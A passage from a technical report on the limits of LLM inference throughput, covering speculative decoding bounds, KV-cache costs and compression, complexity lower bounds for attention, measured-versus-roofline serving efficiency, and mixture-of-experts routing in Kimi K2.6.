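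Measurements on real servers show the same decline. For Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, Liu and colleagues found that the speedup from an EAGLE drafter fell from 1.73× at batch size 1 to 1.21× at 128. Drafting a tree of 21 tokens gave the largest speedup at batch size 1 but was slower than ordinary decoding at 64. In *AgentSpec* (2026), which tested a coding agent on Qwen3-8B, EAGLE-3 was over 2.5 times as fast as ordinary decoding at batch size 1 but slower once the maximum batch exceeded 32. Both are small dense models, which become limited by arithmetic throughput at fairly small batches. Mixtures of experts rarely reach that limit, according to *SPEED-Bench* (2026), so speculation should stay useful for them at larger batches.

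Diffusion has the same weakness to a greater degree. DiffusionGemma computes 256 positions to yield about 20 tokens, or about 13 per token. The original model with prediction heads produces more total output from around 32 simultaneous requests upward, although Google DeepMind had not yet tuned the diffusion model for large batches. If a diffusion version of Kimi K2.6 needed 13 times the decode arithmetic, the rack's ceiling would drop to about a fifth of its original level.

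### Whether unpredictable text caps the method

Some text is hard to guess because the target model itself is undecided, and one might expect this to set a limit. For one class of methods it does. Pankratov and Alistarh (2025), in *Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light*, considered a drafter that chooses its guesses by a fixed rule, costs nothing to run and has perfect knowledge of the target model's probabilities. Its best strategy is to submit the P most probable continuations, where P is the number of tokens the target can check in one pass. For large P, the expected number of tokens per pass is then about

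ln P ÷ μ,

where μ is the average entropy of the target model's next-token distribution, a measure of how undecided it is. The formula describes a tree with P nodes that splits into e^μ branches at each step, and gives its depth.

Pankratov and Alistarh measured an average μ of 0.683 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.153 for Llama 3.3 70B. With P = 60, that gives about 6 tokens per pass for the small model and 27 for the large one. The exact bound, which holds at finite P, is looser, at roughly 23 and 37. Either way, returns diminish quickly, and doubling P adds about one token per pass for the 8B model. EAGLE-3 reaches about half the theoretical limit, which they attribute to its imperfect guesses. Their proof assumes that the uncertainty at each position is independent of the text before it, which they concede is unrealistic for language.

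The limit does not apply to the algorithm of Leviathan and colleagues, because that one draws its drafts at random. Suppose the target model is split evenly between two words. A fixed guess is right half the time. But if the draft model is split evenly too, the acceptance rate is 100%, since the draft's random choice is as good as the one the target would have made. What matters is the mismatch between the models. Kobus and Gündüz (2025), in *Speculative Decoding via Exponential Races*, bound the expected tokens per pass by

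(log V + log(k + 1)) ÷ H,

where V is the size of the vocabulary and H is the entropy of which drafted candidate the server ends up accepting. H is at least the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. As the mismatch shrinks to zero, this lower limit on H goes to zero with it, and unpredictable text alone no longer caps the speedup. For any fixed mismatch, the gain still grows only with the logarithm of the number of drafted tokens.

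A provider can also loosen the acceptance rule. Zorel, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Diffusion is a Tale of Two Tradeoffs*, proved that letting the output distribution drift from the target's by a total variation distance of ε raises the acceptance rate by at most ε, if the server fixes the rule before it sees the drafted token. Starting from an acceptance rate of 0.8, a drift of 0.05 per token can raise the yield from 3.4 to 3.7 tokens per pass. If the server accepts every draft, the output is the draft model's text and the large model is unnecessary. The limit on speculation therefore depends on how closely a small model can imitate a large one, which neither bound determines.

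## Rereading the context: the cost of a long conversation

Speculative decoding lets several tokens share one read of the KV cache, but each read still covers the whole conversation so far. Generating each token therefore requires reading more data as the conversation gets longer, even though the model and the chip stay the same.

### What one token has to read

The cache holds the same amount of data for every earlier token, so for one user

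bytes read per pass = numbers per layer × layers × bytes per number × tokens of context.

Kimi K2.6 stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers. At one byte per number, the precision Epoch AI assumes, that is 35 KB per token of context. Epoch AI's figure for the decode phase is 33 KB. The table uses 33 KB because the batch formulas for the rack are based on it.

| Prompt length, with a 1,000-token answer | Cache read per output token | Rack time for that read | Users whose caches equal the weights | Epoch AI's estimate of world capacity |
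|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 278 MB | 0.48 µs | 1,800 | 20 billion tokens/s |
| 25,000 | 834 MB | 1.4 µs | 600 | 6 billion tokens/s |
| 128,000 | 4.2 GB | 7.3 µs | 120 | 500 million tokens/s |

The capacity estimate is for all the GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025, about 40% of the supply of AI computing power, running only Kimi K2.6. The estimated capacity falls 40-fold from the shortest prompt to the longest, while the cache read grows only 15-fold.

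Most of the difference comes from prefill, because the estimate includes processing the whole prompt for every request, and attention arithmetic grows quadratically with prompt length. Scaled up from the 8,000-token case, the arithmetic for a 128,000-token prompt takes the rack about 11 milliseconds for the weights and roughly 75 for attention. Reading the cache for all 1,000 output tokens takes only 7 milliseconds.

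In a continuing conversation, the server can keep the cache from the previous turn and prefill only the new message. Rereading the cache then takes most of the time. The rack has room for about 3,000 caches of this length. Reading all of them and the weights takes 23 milliseconds per step, which gives about 130,000 tokens per second without speculation, compared with about 11,000 when every prompt has to be prefilled in full. But each conversation occupies 4.2 GB even while its user is away.

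### Shrinking the factors

The main methods for reducing this traffic change different factors in the formula. The last column of this table shows the result of applying each method to Kimi K2.6 with a context of 128,500 tokens, the average length while it answers the longest prompt.

| Method | Factor it shrinks | Cache read per token |
|---|---|---|
| Latent attention (already in use) | Numbers per layer | 4.2 GB instead of about 17 GB |
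| Cache quantization from 8 to 4 bits | Bytes per number | 2.1 GB |
| Sparse attention to 2,048 tokens | Tokens of context read | 67 MB, plus an index |
| Fixed-size state | Tokens of context, replaced by a constant | The same at any length |

In ordinary attention, each layer has many parallel attention heads, and the cache holds a separate key and value for each head. OpenAI's GPT-3 works this way and needs 9 GB of cache for only 2,048 tokens, according to *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025). Many later models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share a key and a value. Latent attention, which first appeared in DeepSeek-V2, stores one short vector per token in each layer, and the model can reconstruct every head's key and value from that vector. DeepSeek-R1 uses latent attention, and its cache is 67 times smaller per token than GPT-3's and about a quarter of what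 grouped-query attention would need in a model of the same width.

Latent attention needs more arithmetic in exchange for its smaller cache. To avoid expanding every cached vector at every step, the server folds the expansion into the query and output calculations once, when it loads the model. Each comparison then involves vectors of 512 numbers instead of 128, which roughly quadruples the attention arithmetic in decode. This is worthwhile on a memory-bound chip, because ordinary attention performs only about one operation per byte of cache, whatever the batch size. Latent attention performs over a hundred times as many, close to the ridge point of current chips. In Kimi K2.6, memory reads and arithmetic already take similar amounts of time per user at 8,500 tokens of context, so shrinking the cache alone would soon make arithmetic the slower of the two at large batch sizes.

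Quantization stores the cached numbers in fewer bits, which also lets more conversations fit in memory. A few of these numbers are much larger than the rest, and coarse rounding handles them badly. *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes several approaches. KIVI rounds keys channel by channel and values token by token, KVQuant handles the outliers separately, and TurboQuant applies a random rotation before rounding.

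Sparse attention keeps the whole cache but reads only part of it. The simplest kind reads a window of recent tokens. A more flexible kind scores all earlier tokens using a compact index and attends only to the best matches. If Kimi K2.6 read 2,048 entries per layer instead of 128,500, those entries would total 67 MB. If the index held 64 one-byte numbers per token in each layer, scanning it would add 500 MB. The total would then fall about sevenfold instead of 63-fold, and it would still grow in proportion to the context. Sparse attention also cuts the attention arithmetic in prefill, which was the largest cost for long prompts with nothing already cached.

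A server can also delete cache entries, which saves memory as well as bandwidth, but it must predict which ones later tokens will need. Chen and colleagues proved that if no query aligns closely with any key, keeping a uniform random sample of tokens is nearly the best rule among those that choose before seeing any query. They measured three models with 8 billion parameters and found them in or near that situation.

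For most realistic settings, the number of tokens the server must keep grows roughly as e^(0.6 × R²), ignoring smaller factors. Here R² is the product of the key and query vectors' lengths divided by the square root of their dimension. With lengths of 15, the low end of the usual range, and 128 dimensions, R² is about 20 and the formula gives about 150,000 tokens. That is more than the 128,000 tokens in the conversation, so the theory guarantees no saving there. Deleting tokens at random still does well on some reasoning benchmarks, probably because real text is easier than the worst case the proof has to cover.

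Recurrent networks and state-space models summarize the past in a fixed number of values, rather than a growing cache, and update those values after each token. The amount of reading and arithmetic per token therefore does not depend on the length of the conversation, but the model cannot recover information that an update discards.

### How much state recall requires

A model's state cannot hold more bits of information than its own size in bits. Suppose a model reads n random bits and must then be able to repeat them. There are 2^n possible inputs. After reading, the model's answers depend only on its state and its weights, and the weights are the same for every input. If two inputs left it in the same state, it would answer both in the same way and be wrong about at least one. It therefore needs at least 2^n distinct states, so its state must be at least n bits in size.

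Tolerating errors lowers the requirement. If the model must return any single bit on request with probability p of being correct, it needs at least (1 − H(p)) × n bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). At 90% accuracy, it still needs at least 0.53 × n bits.

This limit applies to every design and chip, but current models are far from it. A token from a vocabulary of 160,000 carries at most 17.3 bits, so 128,500 tokens carry at most 2.2 million bits, or about 280 KB. Kimi K2.6's cache for that many tokens is 15,000 times as large. Ordinary text is far more predictable than random tokens, so the real gap is wider.

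Much of this extra storage saves time. A server could keep just the 280 KB of text and rebuild the cache for every output token, but that would take about 85 milliseconds of rack time per token instead of 7 microseconds. The counting argument applies to storage and gives no useful lower bound on the bytes read per token, because a question about one paragraph of a long document might require reading only that paragraph. It also doesn't rule out fixed-size states for conversations of practical length, since 10 MB could in principle hold 4.6 million arbitrary tokens.

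A model that must reproduce the output of ordinary attention faces a tighter limit. According to Chen and colleagues, Haris and Onak proved in 2025 that approximating every number in that output requires on the order of n × d bits in the worst case, for n tokens whose vectors have d dimensions, and that this many bits is nearly enough. The bound is a constant number of bits for each number in an ordinary cache. Quantization can reduce the bits per number toward that constant, but for worst-case inputs no encoding can keep the state from growing with the context.

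### The case that attention needs quadratic time

Ordinary attention over a prompt of n tokens makes about n² comparisons. Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* that, if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no algorithm can compute attention in time n^(2−δ) for any fixed δ > 0, even approximately. Alman and Song (2023) showed in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* that this limit depends on the size of the numbers in the queries and keys. If those numbers grow more slowly than √(log n), a nearly linear-time algorithm can approximate attention closely. Once they reach that order, no algorithm can do so in time n^(2−δ), under the same hypothesis.

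The hypothesis is about k-SAT, a standard problem in logic. An input has n yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses, each an "or" of at most k variables or their negations. The task is to decide whether some setting of the variables makes every clause true. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis is that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps.

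The proofs connect k-SAT to attention through the orthogonal vectors problem. Given two lists of N vectors of zeros and ones, the task is to find one vector from each list such that no position holds a 1 in both.

A formula can be turned into vectors by splitting its n variables into two halves and listing all 2^(n/2) settings of each half. Each setting becomes a vector with one position per clause, containing 0 if the setting already makes the clause true and 1 otherwise. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) gives an example with the clauses (x₁ or y₁), (not x₁ or y₂) and (x₂ or not y₁). Setting x = (0, 1) gives the vector (1, 0, 0), and y = (1, 0) gives (0, 1, 1). No position contains a 1 in both vectors, so the two settings together satisfy the formula. Setting y = (0, 0) instead gives (1, 1, 0), which shares a 1 with the vector for x in the first position, so the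 first clause is false.

Here N is 2^(n/2), so checking all pairs takes N² = 2^n steps. An algorithm that found orthogonal vectors in N^(2−δ) steps would solve k-SAT in about 2^((1−δ/2)n) steps, which would contradict the hypothesis.

The remaining step is to solve orthogonal vectors using attention. The vectors in one list are the queries, and the negatives of the vectors in the other list are the keys. An orthogonal pair then has a score of 0, and every other pair has a score of −1 or less. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) gives a simple way to find the highest score. The values are set equal to the keys, and all the scores are multiplied by a constant β. The dot product of the attention output and the original query is then a weighted average of that query's scores, and it lies within (ln N)/β of the highest one. If β is greater than 2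 ln N, rounding to the nearest integer gives the highest score exactly, and a result of 0 means an orthogonal pair exists.

### What the refutation took away

In October 2026, AI systems at two companies found k-SAT algorithms that the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis had ruled out. OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(n log log n ÷ √(log n)) steps for any fixed k, as the theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Because the exponent grows more slowly than n, the algorithm refutes the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some c > 0. The strong version implies the ordinary one, so it is false too. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a similar result, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model found without human input. Both results come with computer-checked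 proofs.

Keles and colleagues, like Alman and Song, proved that a fast attention algorithm would yield a fast algorithm for k-SAT, and this still holds. But it was a reason to doubt fast attention only while fast k-SAT seemed impossible, so the theorems as originally stated no longer rule out any attention algorithm. Alman and Song's nearly linear algorithm for small entries never depended on the hypothesis, so it is unaffected.

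The refutation doesn't provide a fast attention algorithm, because the reductions turn attention algorithms into k-SAT algorithms, not the reverse. The k-SAT algorithm also has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound runs an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

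### Orthogonal vectors as the new premise

One can prove a quadratic lower bound for attention without relying on k-SAT by assuming directly that orthogonal vectors are hard to find. The usual form of the orthogonal vectors conjecture is that for every ε > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves the problem in N^(2−ε) steps for vectors of dimension c log N. Huang and Chen use their method of reading off the highest score to show that, under this conjecture, attention needs nearly quadratic time whenever the dimension of the vectors grows with n, however slowly.

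Faster algorithms exist if the dimension d stays fixed. One takes about n^(2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1)) steps, which is nearly linear for two or three dimensions and n^1.5 for six or seven. With the 128 dimensions of a typical attention head, the exponent is about 1.97. At 128,000 tokens, that would cut the work by a factor of 1.4 at most, and the overheads the formula leaves out would probably outweigh this saving.

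The conjecture is still open, according to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026). The best known algorithm takes N^(2 − 1/O(log c)) steps, which approaches N² as c grows, and nobody knows how to use the new k-SAT algorithms to improve on it. Chukhin also proved, without assuming any hypothesis, that a circuit with a fixed number of layers of "and" and "or" gates needs nearly N² gates to solve the problem once the dimension is a large enough power of log N. This is only weak evidence about real programs, which can do things that such circuits cannot do efficiently, such as checking whether a long string has an odd number of ones.

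The conjecture has less support than it had in September 2026. A main reason to believe it was that a counterexample would have refuted the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. Related conjectures also proved false within weeks. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Williams, 2026) solved 3SUM, which asks whether any three of n integers add up to zero, in n^1.9992 steps. Researchers had believed n² was essentially the best possible. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) then gave faster algorithms for some problems related to orthogonal vectors.

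*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) suggests replacing the failed hypothesis with one from 1990, and proves the older hypothesis equivalent to the statement that 3-SAT has no algorithm with running time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any ε > 0. This rescues many older results in slightly weaker form. But the 1990 hypothesis allows algorithms that take 2^(0.01n) steps, so it can't rule out an N^(2−δ) algorithm for orthogonal vectors.

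Another hypothesis that Brunner and colleagues list as still open does support the attention bounds. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm can decide the satisfiability of formulas with clauses of any length in 2^((1−ε)n) steps times a polynomial in the number of clauses. The construction of vectors from settings works for clauses of any length, so a method for finding orthogonal vectors in N^(2−δ) steps times a polynomial in the dimension would refute the hypothesis, as would an equally fast attention algorithm. The quadratic bound therefore still follows from a hypothesis about satisfiability, but for vectors whose dimension can be much larger than c log N. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* derives a similar barrier from a new assumption, for dimensions up to about (log N)^(2+ε).

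Nearly quadratic time thus remains a reasonable guess for exact or very accurate attention on worst-case inputs. A faster algorithm would not necessarily save much computation. If its exponent were 1.9992, the same as that of the new 3SUM algorithm, it would save about 1% at 128,000 tokens before overheads. The bounds also apply only to algorithms that reproduce softmax attention, the standard form. A model trained with sparse attention or a fixed-size state computes a different function, so neither the old theorems nor their replacements set a minimum on the computation it needs.

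## How far deployed systems fall short of the hardware ceiling

The ceilings calculated so far assume that chips reach the arithmetic rate and memory bandwidth on their data sheets. Servers in use fall short of that, and better software can recover some of the difference without changing the model. A fair measure of the difference is

share of ceiling = measured throughput ÷ roofline throughput,

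with the same model, chip, context length and speed per user on both sides. A mismatch in any of these can make the gap look hundreds of times too large.

### Gaps that mostly disappear

Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, on an H100 serving one user at 16-bit precision. Each token took 14.8 milliseconds and about 15 billion operations, so the chip performed roughly 1 trillion operations per second, or 1/960 of its peak rate of 989 trillion. The chip also has to read 15.3 GB of weights and cache for every token, which takes 4.6 milliseconds at its rated bandwidth, so it ran 3.2 times slower than its memory allows. Faster code cannot recover the remaining factor of 300 while the server produces one token per read, because the read takes about 300 times as long as the arithmetic would at the chip's peak rate.

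Decoding with large batches can also seem far below the hardware limit when it is close to it. *SLIM* (Recasens, Agullo et al., 2026) profiled decode on an H100 and found that the attention kernel (a kernel is one of the small programs that a GPU runs in sequence) never exceeded 6 trillion operations per second, less than a hundredth of the chip's peak. For Mistral-7B with 258 requests, this kernel performs 3.96 operations per byte, and the version of the H100 tested reads 1.62 TB/s, so the roofline is 6.4 trillion operations per second. The kernel reached 5.9 trillion, or 92% of the roofline.

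The share was 28% with four requests and rose as the total number of tokens in context grew, whether from more requests, longer prompts or longer answers. The arithmetic intensity stayed near 4 throughout. Above a batch size of about 64, attention took most of the decode time and throughput flattened. At that point, optimizing the attention code further would gain almost nothing, and only a smaller or sparser cache would help.

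Few chips reach the speeds on their data sheets, even in simple tests. *RooflineBench* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws its rooflines from the arithmetic rate and bandwidth measured on small devices. On an Apple M1 Pro, the measured ridge point was 36 operations per byte. Long prompts with short answers came closest to it, and short prompts with long answers were furthest away. As the depth of a Qwen2.5 model increased from 2 to 64 layers, speed rose because fixed overheads shrank relative to the work, but operations per byte peaked at three to five layers and then fell. The absolute figures are hard to believe, because the plotted speeds for long answers to short prompts are about 50 million operations per second, at which a model with 1.5 billion parameters would need a minute per token.

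### What a fast chip loses with one user

Chen's full study covered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, four NVIDIA GPUs and four context lengths from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. Four of the 48 combinations ran out of memory. For Qwen-2.5-7B at the shortest context, the share of the memory ceiling fell as the memory got faster:

| GPU | Rated bandwidth | Share of the memory ceiling |
|---|---|---|
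| L4 | 0.30 TB/s | 81% |
| L40S | 0.86 TB/s | 72% |
| A100 | 2.04 TB/s | 31% |
| H100 | 3.35 TB/s | 27% |

(The H100 figure comes from a run at 17 milliseconds per token. Ten later sessions averaged 14.8, which makes it 31%.)

Chen attributes this to the CPU, which has to launch each kernel and takes about as long to do so for a slow GPU as for a fast one. To test this, Chen used CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature that records the sequence of kernels once and replays it without launching each one separately. It made the H100 1.26 times as fast and the L4 1.03 times as fast, so only the H100 exceeded the threshold of 1.15 that Chen had set beforehand.

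The test shows that launch overhead contributes to the gap, but CUDA Graphs removed only 3 of the 10 milliseconds that the H100 spent above its memory floor. The chip still reached only 39% of the ceiling. Launching therefore explains less than a third of the gap that Chen attributes to it. The overhead also matters less with more users, since going from one request to four lengthened each step by a quarter and raised output 3.2-fold.

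Poor kernels can waste more time than launching does. On the L4, 4-bit weights lower the minimum time per token from 51 milliseconds to 13. With bitsandbytes, a common library, the actual time fell only from 62 milliseconds to 59. AutoAWQ took 45 milliseconds, and ExLlamaV2, which has kernels tuned for that generation of GPU, took 17. All three ran the same model on the same chip with about the same number of bits per weight, but the slowest took 3.4 times as long as the fastest.

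### Epoch AI's calibration

A rack has more ways to lose time than a single chip does, because its GPUs also wait for each other. Epoch AI corrected its roofline estimate for the Kimi K2.6 rack with three parameters:

- Compute efficiency is the fraction of the rated arithmetic speed that the chips reach.
- Bandwidth efficiency is the same fraction for memory.
- Per-step latency is a fixed delay on every pass, whatever the batch size.

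Epoch AI fitted the parameters to 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core architecture, on NVIDIA GPUs. The runs came from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public collection of inference tests. For each run, it compared the predicted and measured time to the first token and time per later token, and it chose the parameters that minimized the median errors. Using medians kept badly configured runs from distorting the fit.

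The result was 65% compute efficiency, 30% bandwidth efficiency and 5 milliseconds of latency per pass. Without speculation, the time for B users to receive 1,000 tokens each then becomes roughly

the greater of 1.5 × B ÷ 0.65 and (869 + 0.5 × B) ÷ 0.30, plus 5,000 milliseconds.

With 10,000 users, this gives 356,000 tokens per second, or about 36 per user. In Epoch AI's fuller calculation, which includes speculative decoding, the rack's throughput drops from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

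That is a loss of only 1.6×, but the uncorrected model overestimated the 111 runs by 5× on average, mainly because of batch size. A rack with thousands of users is compute-bound, so the 65% accounts for nearly all of the loss. With 500 users, the low bandwidth efficiency and the latency matter much more, and the corrected formula gives 57,000 tokens per second, compared with 447,000 from the roofline.

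The 92% that Recasens and colleagues measured describes one kernel on one chip, whereas Epoch AI's 30% also includes the time GPUs spend sending results to each other, which Epoch AI's model does not treat separately. Each pass of Kimi K2.5 involves about 120 exchanges in which every GPU sends data to every other, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5*. Better software can run some of this communication at the same time as other work, but how much of the missing 70% it could recover is unknown.

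The 400,000 is also an extrapolation. Even the highest-throughput Kimi runs in the collection used far fewer than 72 GPUs.

### What users pay for speed

SemiAnalysis tested Kimi K2.5 on GB200 GPUs in April 2026, with 4-bit weights, prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,024. Its figures appear to include input tokens, so only a ninth of the tokens counted would be output. The table shows the output scaled to a full rack, compared with the roofline of 667,000 tokens per second, which the rack could in theory reach at any speed up to 770 tokens per second per user.

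| Speed per user (tokens/s) | Input and output tokens/s per GPU | Output tokens/s for 72 GPUs | Share of the roofline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 12,587 | 101,000 | 15% |
| 36 | 12,576 | 101,000 | 15% |
| 49 | 6,885 | 55,000 | 8% |
| 78 | 2,173 | 17,000 | 2.6% |
| 141 | 231 | 1,800 | 0.3% |

The best result is about a quarter of Epoch AI's corrected estimate. This may be partly because each test spread decode over only 4 to 16 GPUs, so a rack would hold several copies of the model and read the weights separately for each. The tests also ran without speculative decoding.

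In the April data, output per GPU stays level up to 36 tokens per second per user and then falls steeply. Raising the speed sixfold, from 23 to 141 tokens per second per user, cut output 54-fold. A later SemiAnalysis snapshot, which pools three closely related Kimi models, shows a gentler fall, from 8,980 tokens per second per GPU at 64 tokens per second per user to 733 at 141. The cost per million tokens rises from $0.06 to $0.70 over that range. The later output at 141 is three times the April figure, so poor software caused some of the drop seen in April.

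Long agent sessions show a similar tradeoff between throughput and speed per user. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* reports 4,579 tokens per second per GPU when each user receives 50 tokens per second, compared with a peak of 9,890 per GPU.

### Faster software on the same chips

The most direct evidence of waste is a system that gets faster while its chips stay the same.

| Test | Chips | Change | Gain |
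|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | GB300 | Six months of updates | 2.77× |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | GB300 | Six months of updates | 1.68× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | GB300 | Six months of updates | 1.52× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | GB300 | Six months of updates | 1.21× |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro at 50 tokens/s per user | B200 | Six weeks of updates | 1.7× |
| Kimi K2.5, agentic coding | 24 GB200 | Basic against full serving software | about 3× |

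The first four rows come from NVIDIA, which compared its own and its partners' entries in two rounds of MLPerf Inference, the MLCommons benchmark. In the offline test, all requests are available from the start. In the server test, requests arrive over time and answers must meet a speed requirement. The server rate for DeepSeek-R1 rose from 50% of the offline rate to 82%, so meeting the speed requirement reduced throughput much less in the later round. NVIDIA credits faster and merged kernels, along with better balancing of prompts among the GPUs.

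Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tracked a new model from the day of its release. On AMD's MI355X, throughput rose more than 100-fold in about a month, but mostly because the launch software was barely usable, giving each user one or two tokens per second. Engineers had to replace generic fallback code with kernels written for the chip. The 1.7× gain on NVIDIA's B200, which had worked properly from the first day, is a better measure of the waste in a functioning system.

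The last row comes from a vendor benchmark, NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5 Feature-Stack Benchmark*. It compares plain serving, which sends each request to the next group of GPUs in turn, with a system that separates prefill from decode and adds other improvements. The gain depends on the baseline, so a provider that already runs prefill and decode separately would see a smaller one.

The gains continued in the next MLPerf round, in September 2026. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that software improved NVIDIA's results by up to 1.6× over April. Rißka's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* reports gains of up to 36% for Intel's graphics cards on an unchanged setup. It also reports that results overall were about 5.7 times higher than a year earlier, but that figure includes gains from newer chips and larger clusters as well as software. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with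 288 GPUs* cautions that results from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel are only partly comparable, since each company chooses its own systems, models and tests. Comparing a system with its own earlier results avoids most of that problem.

### How much of Vera Rubin's gain is hardware

The largest gains that vendors report are between chip generations. *More Performance From Every Byte* (Elmeleegy, 2026), written for NVIDIA, reports up to 30 times the agentic throughput per dollar on Vera Rubin compared with Blackwell Ultra, the generation of the GB300. Memory capacity per GPU rose by only about 3%. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) describes NVIDIA's own August measurements, which show up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt.

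The gains in MLPerf are far smaller. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Vera Rubin was 95% faster than the GB300 on DeepSeek-R1, and Rißka reports leads of up to 2.5× and 3.7×. Rißka attributes much of the gain to power, because the new chip draws 2,300 watts and the GB300 draws at most 1,400.

The workload and the required speed explain much of the difference. The claim of 30× per dollar uses a test released in August in *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026). The test replays coding sessions with up to a million tokens of context. The server can reuse more than 95% of the input from its cache, so memory bandwidth matters more than for short prompts.

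A fixed speed requirement makes the ratio larger still. NVIDIA (2026) published results from another MLCommons test, MLPerf Endpoints, with Kimi K3 at no less than 50 tokens per second per user. A Vera Rubin system with 32 GPUs served 1,024 requests at once and produced 41,414 tokens per second. A GB300 system with 48 GPUs served only 48 requests and produced 2,210. That is 28 times as much per GPU and 11 times as much per kilowatt. The GB300 was handling one request per GPU, so it was probably far down the steep part of its curve, where each extra bit of speed costs most of the output. At a lower speed it would have served many more users and the ratio would have shrunk. (The Vera Rubin result was still awaiting verification by MLCommons.)

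NVIDIA does not separate the contributions of hardware and software to the 30×. Some of the techniques that Elmeleegy lists, such as storing the KV cache in 4 bits, also work on Blackwell chips, so those older machines could get part of the gain. They cannot get the part that comes from the newer hardware's extra bandwidth and arithmetic throughput, so that part does not count for a fixed stock of chips.

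### Waste, speed and idle machines

For a rack that serves many users at about 35 tokens per second, Epoch AI's calibration gives a gap of 1.6×, and the April tests give 6.6×. The smaller gap is probably close to the minimum that software can achieve, since even large matrix multiplications rarely reach a chip's rated speed. The larger gap includes real waste. Repeated gains of 1.2× to 3× on unchanged chips show that ordinary servers in 2025 and 2026 had room to improve, though each gain leaves less room for the next. The leading closed labs do not publish figures and may already have narrowed the gap further.

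The best public evidence from a working service is DeepSeek's account of one day in February 2025. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces its throughput. On average, each prefill node of eight H800 GPUs processed 73,700 input tokens per second, including cached tokens, and each decode node of the same size generated 14,800 output tokens per second. Over the day the service handled 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens, which at those rates implies about 96 prefill nodes and 131 decode nodes. This split is much more even than the tenfold ratio that Ho and colleagues give.

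Each output token required rereading a cache of 4,989 tokens on average. DeepSeek's cache has the same layout as Kimi K2.6's, so at one or two bytes per number, a decode node read 2.6 to 5.2 TB/s of cache, while its eight GPUs can read 26.8 TB/s. Weights add some traffic, but each node's share is small because DeepSeek spreads the experts over many nodes. The service therefore used perhaps 10% to 25% of its memory bandwidth for decode, on chips with slower links than those in a GB200 rack. Each user received only 20 to 22 tokens per second, so high per-user speed does not explain the low bandwidth use.

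Serving tokens faster can add much more to the cost than this waste does. In SemiAnalysis's later results, going from 64 to 141 tokens per second per user raises the cost per token by a factor of 12. A provider can avoid that increase only when customers are willing to wait, as with long jobs run overnight. Cost is flat between 23 and 36 tokens per second, which fits Pope's argument that a slow mode would save little. AI workers that already run at 35 tokens per second therefore have little to gain from running slower.

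Demand also varies over the day. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) gives a peak of 278 nodes in use and an average of 226.75. A company that kept all 278 running for inference would leave 18% of them idle on average. DeepSeek instead moves spare nodes to research and training at night. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has cut usage quotas at peak hours and encouraged customers to use its models at other times. The node figures probably understate idle capacity, since a node counts as in use even when its batch is half empty.

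## Mixture of experts and the fewest parameters a token can use

Better software brings a rack closer to the ceiling for the model it runs. That ceiling depends largely on how many parameters each token uses, and developers can lower that number without shrinking the model by using a mixture of experts, as in Kimi K2.6.

### How a token finds its experts

Language models alternate between attention and feed-forward blocks, which transform each token on its own. A mixture of experts replaces most of the feed-forward blocks with large sets of smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router that chooses among them. In Kimi K2.6, 60 of the 61 layers work this way:

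1. The token arrives from attention as a vector, a list of 7,168 numbers.
2. The router multiplies the vector by a matrix with one row per expert, which gives 384 scores.
3. The layer keeps the 8 experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights.
4. Each chosen expert multiplies the vector by two matrices to get two lists of 2,048 numbers, combines them, and uses a third matrix to get back to 7,168 numbers.
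5. The layer adds up the 8 results according to their weights, adds the output of one shared expert that processes every token, and passes the sum on.

With the dimensions in Moonshot AI's model card, each expert has 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 parameters, or about 44 million. There are 385 experts in each of the 60 layers, so together they hold 1.02 trillion parameters, nearly the whole model. A token uses nine experts per layer, or about 24 billion parameters in total. The other 8 billion of its 32 billion active parameters are mostly attention, and every token uses them.

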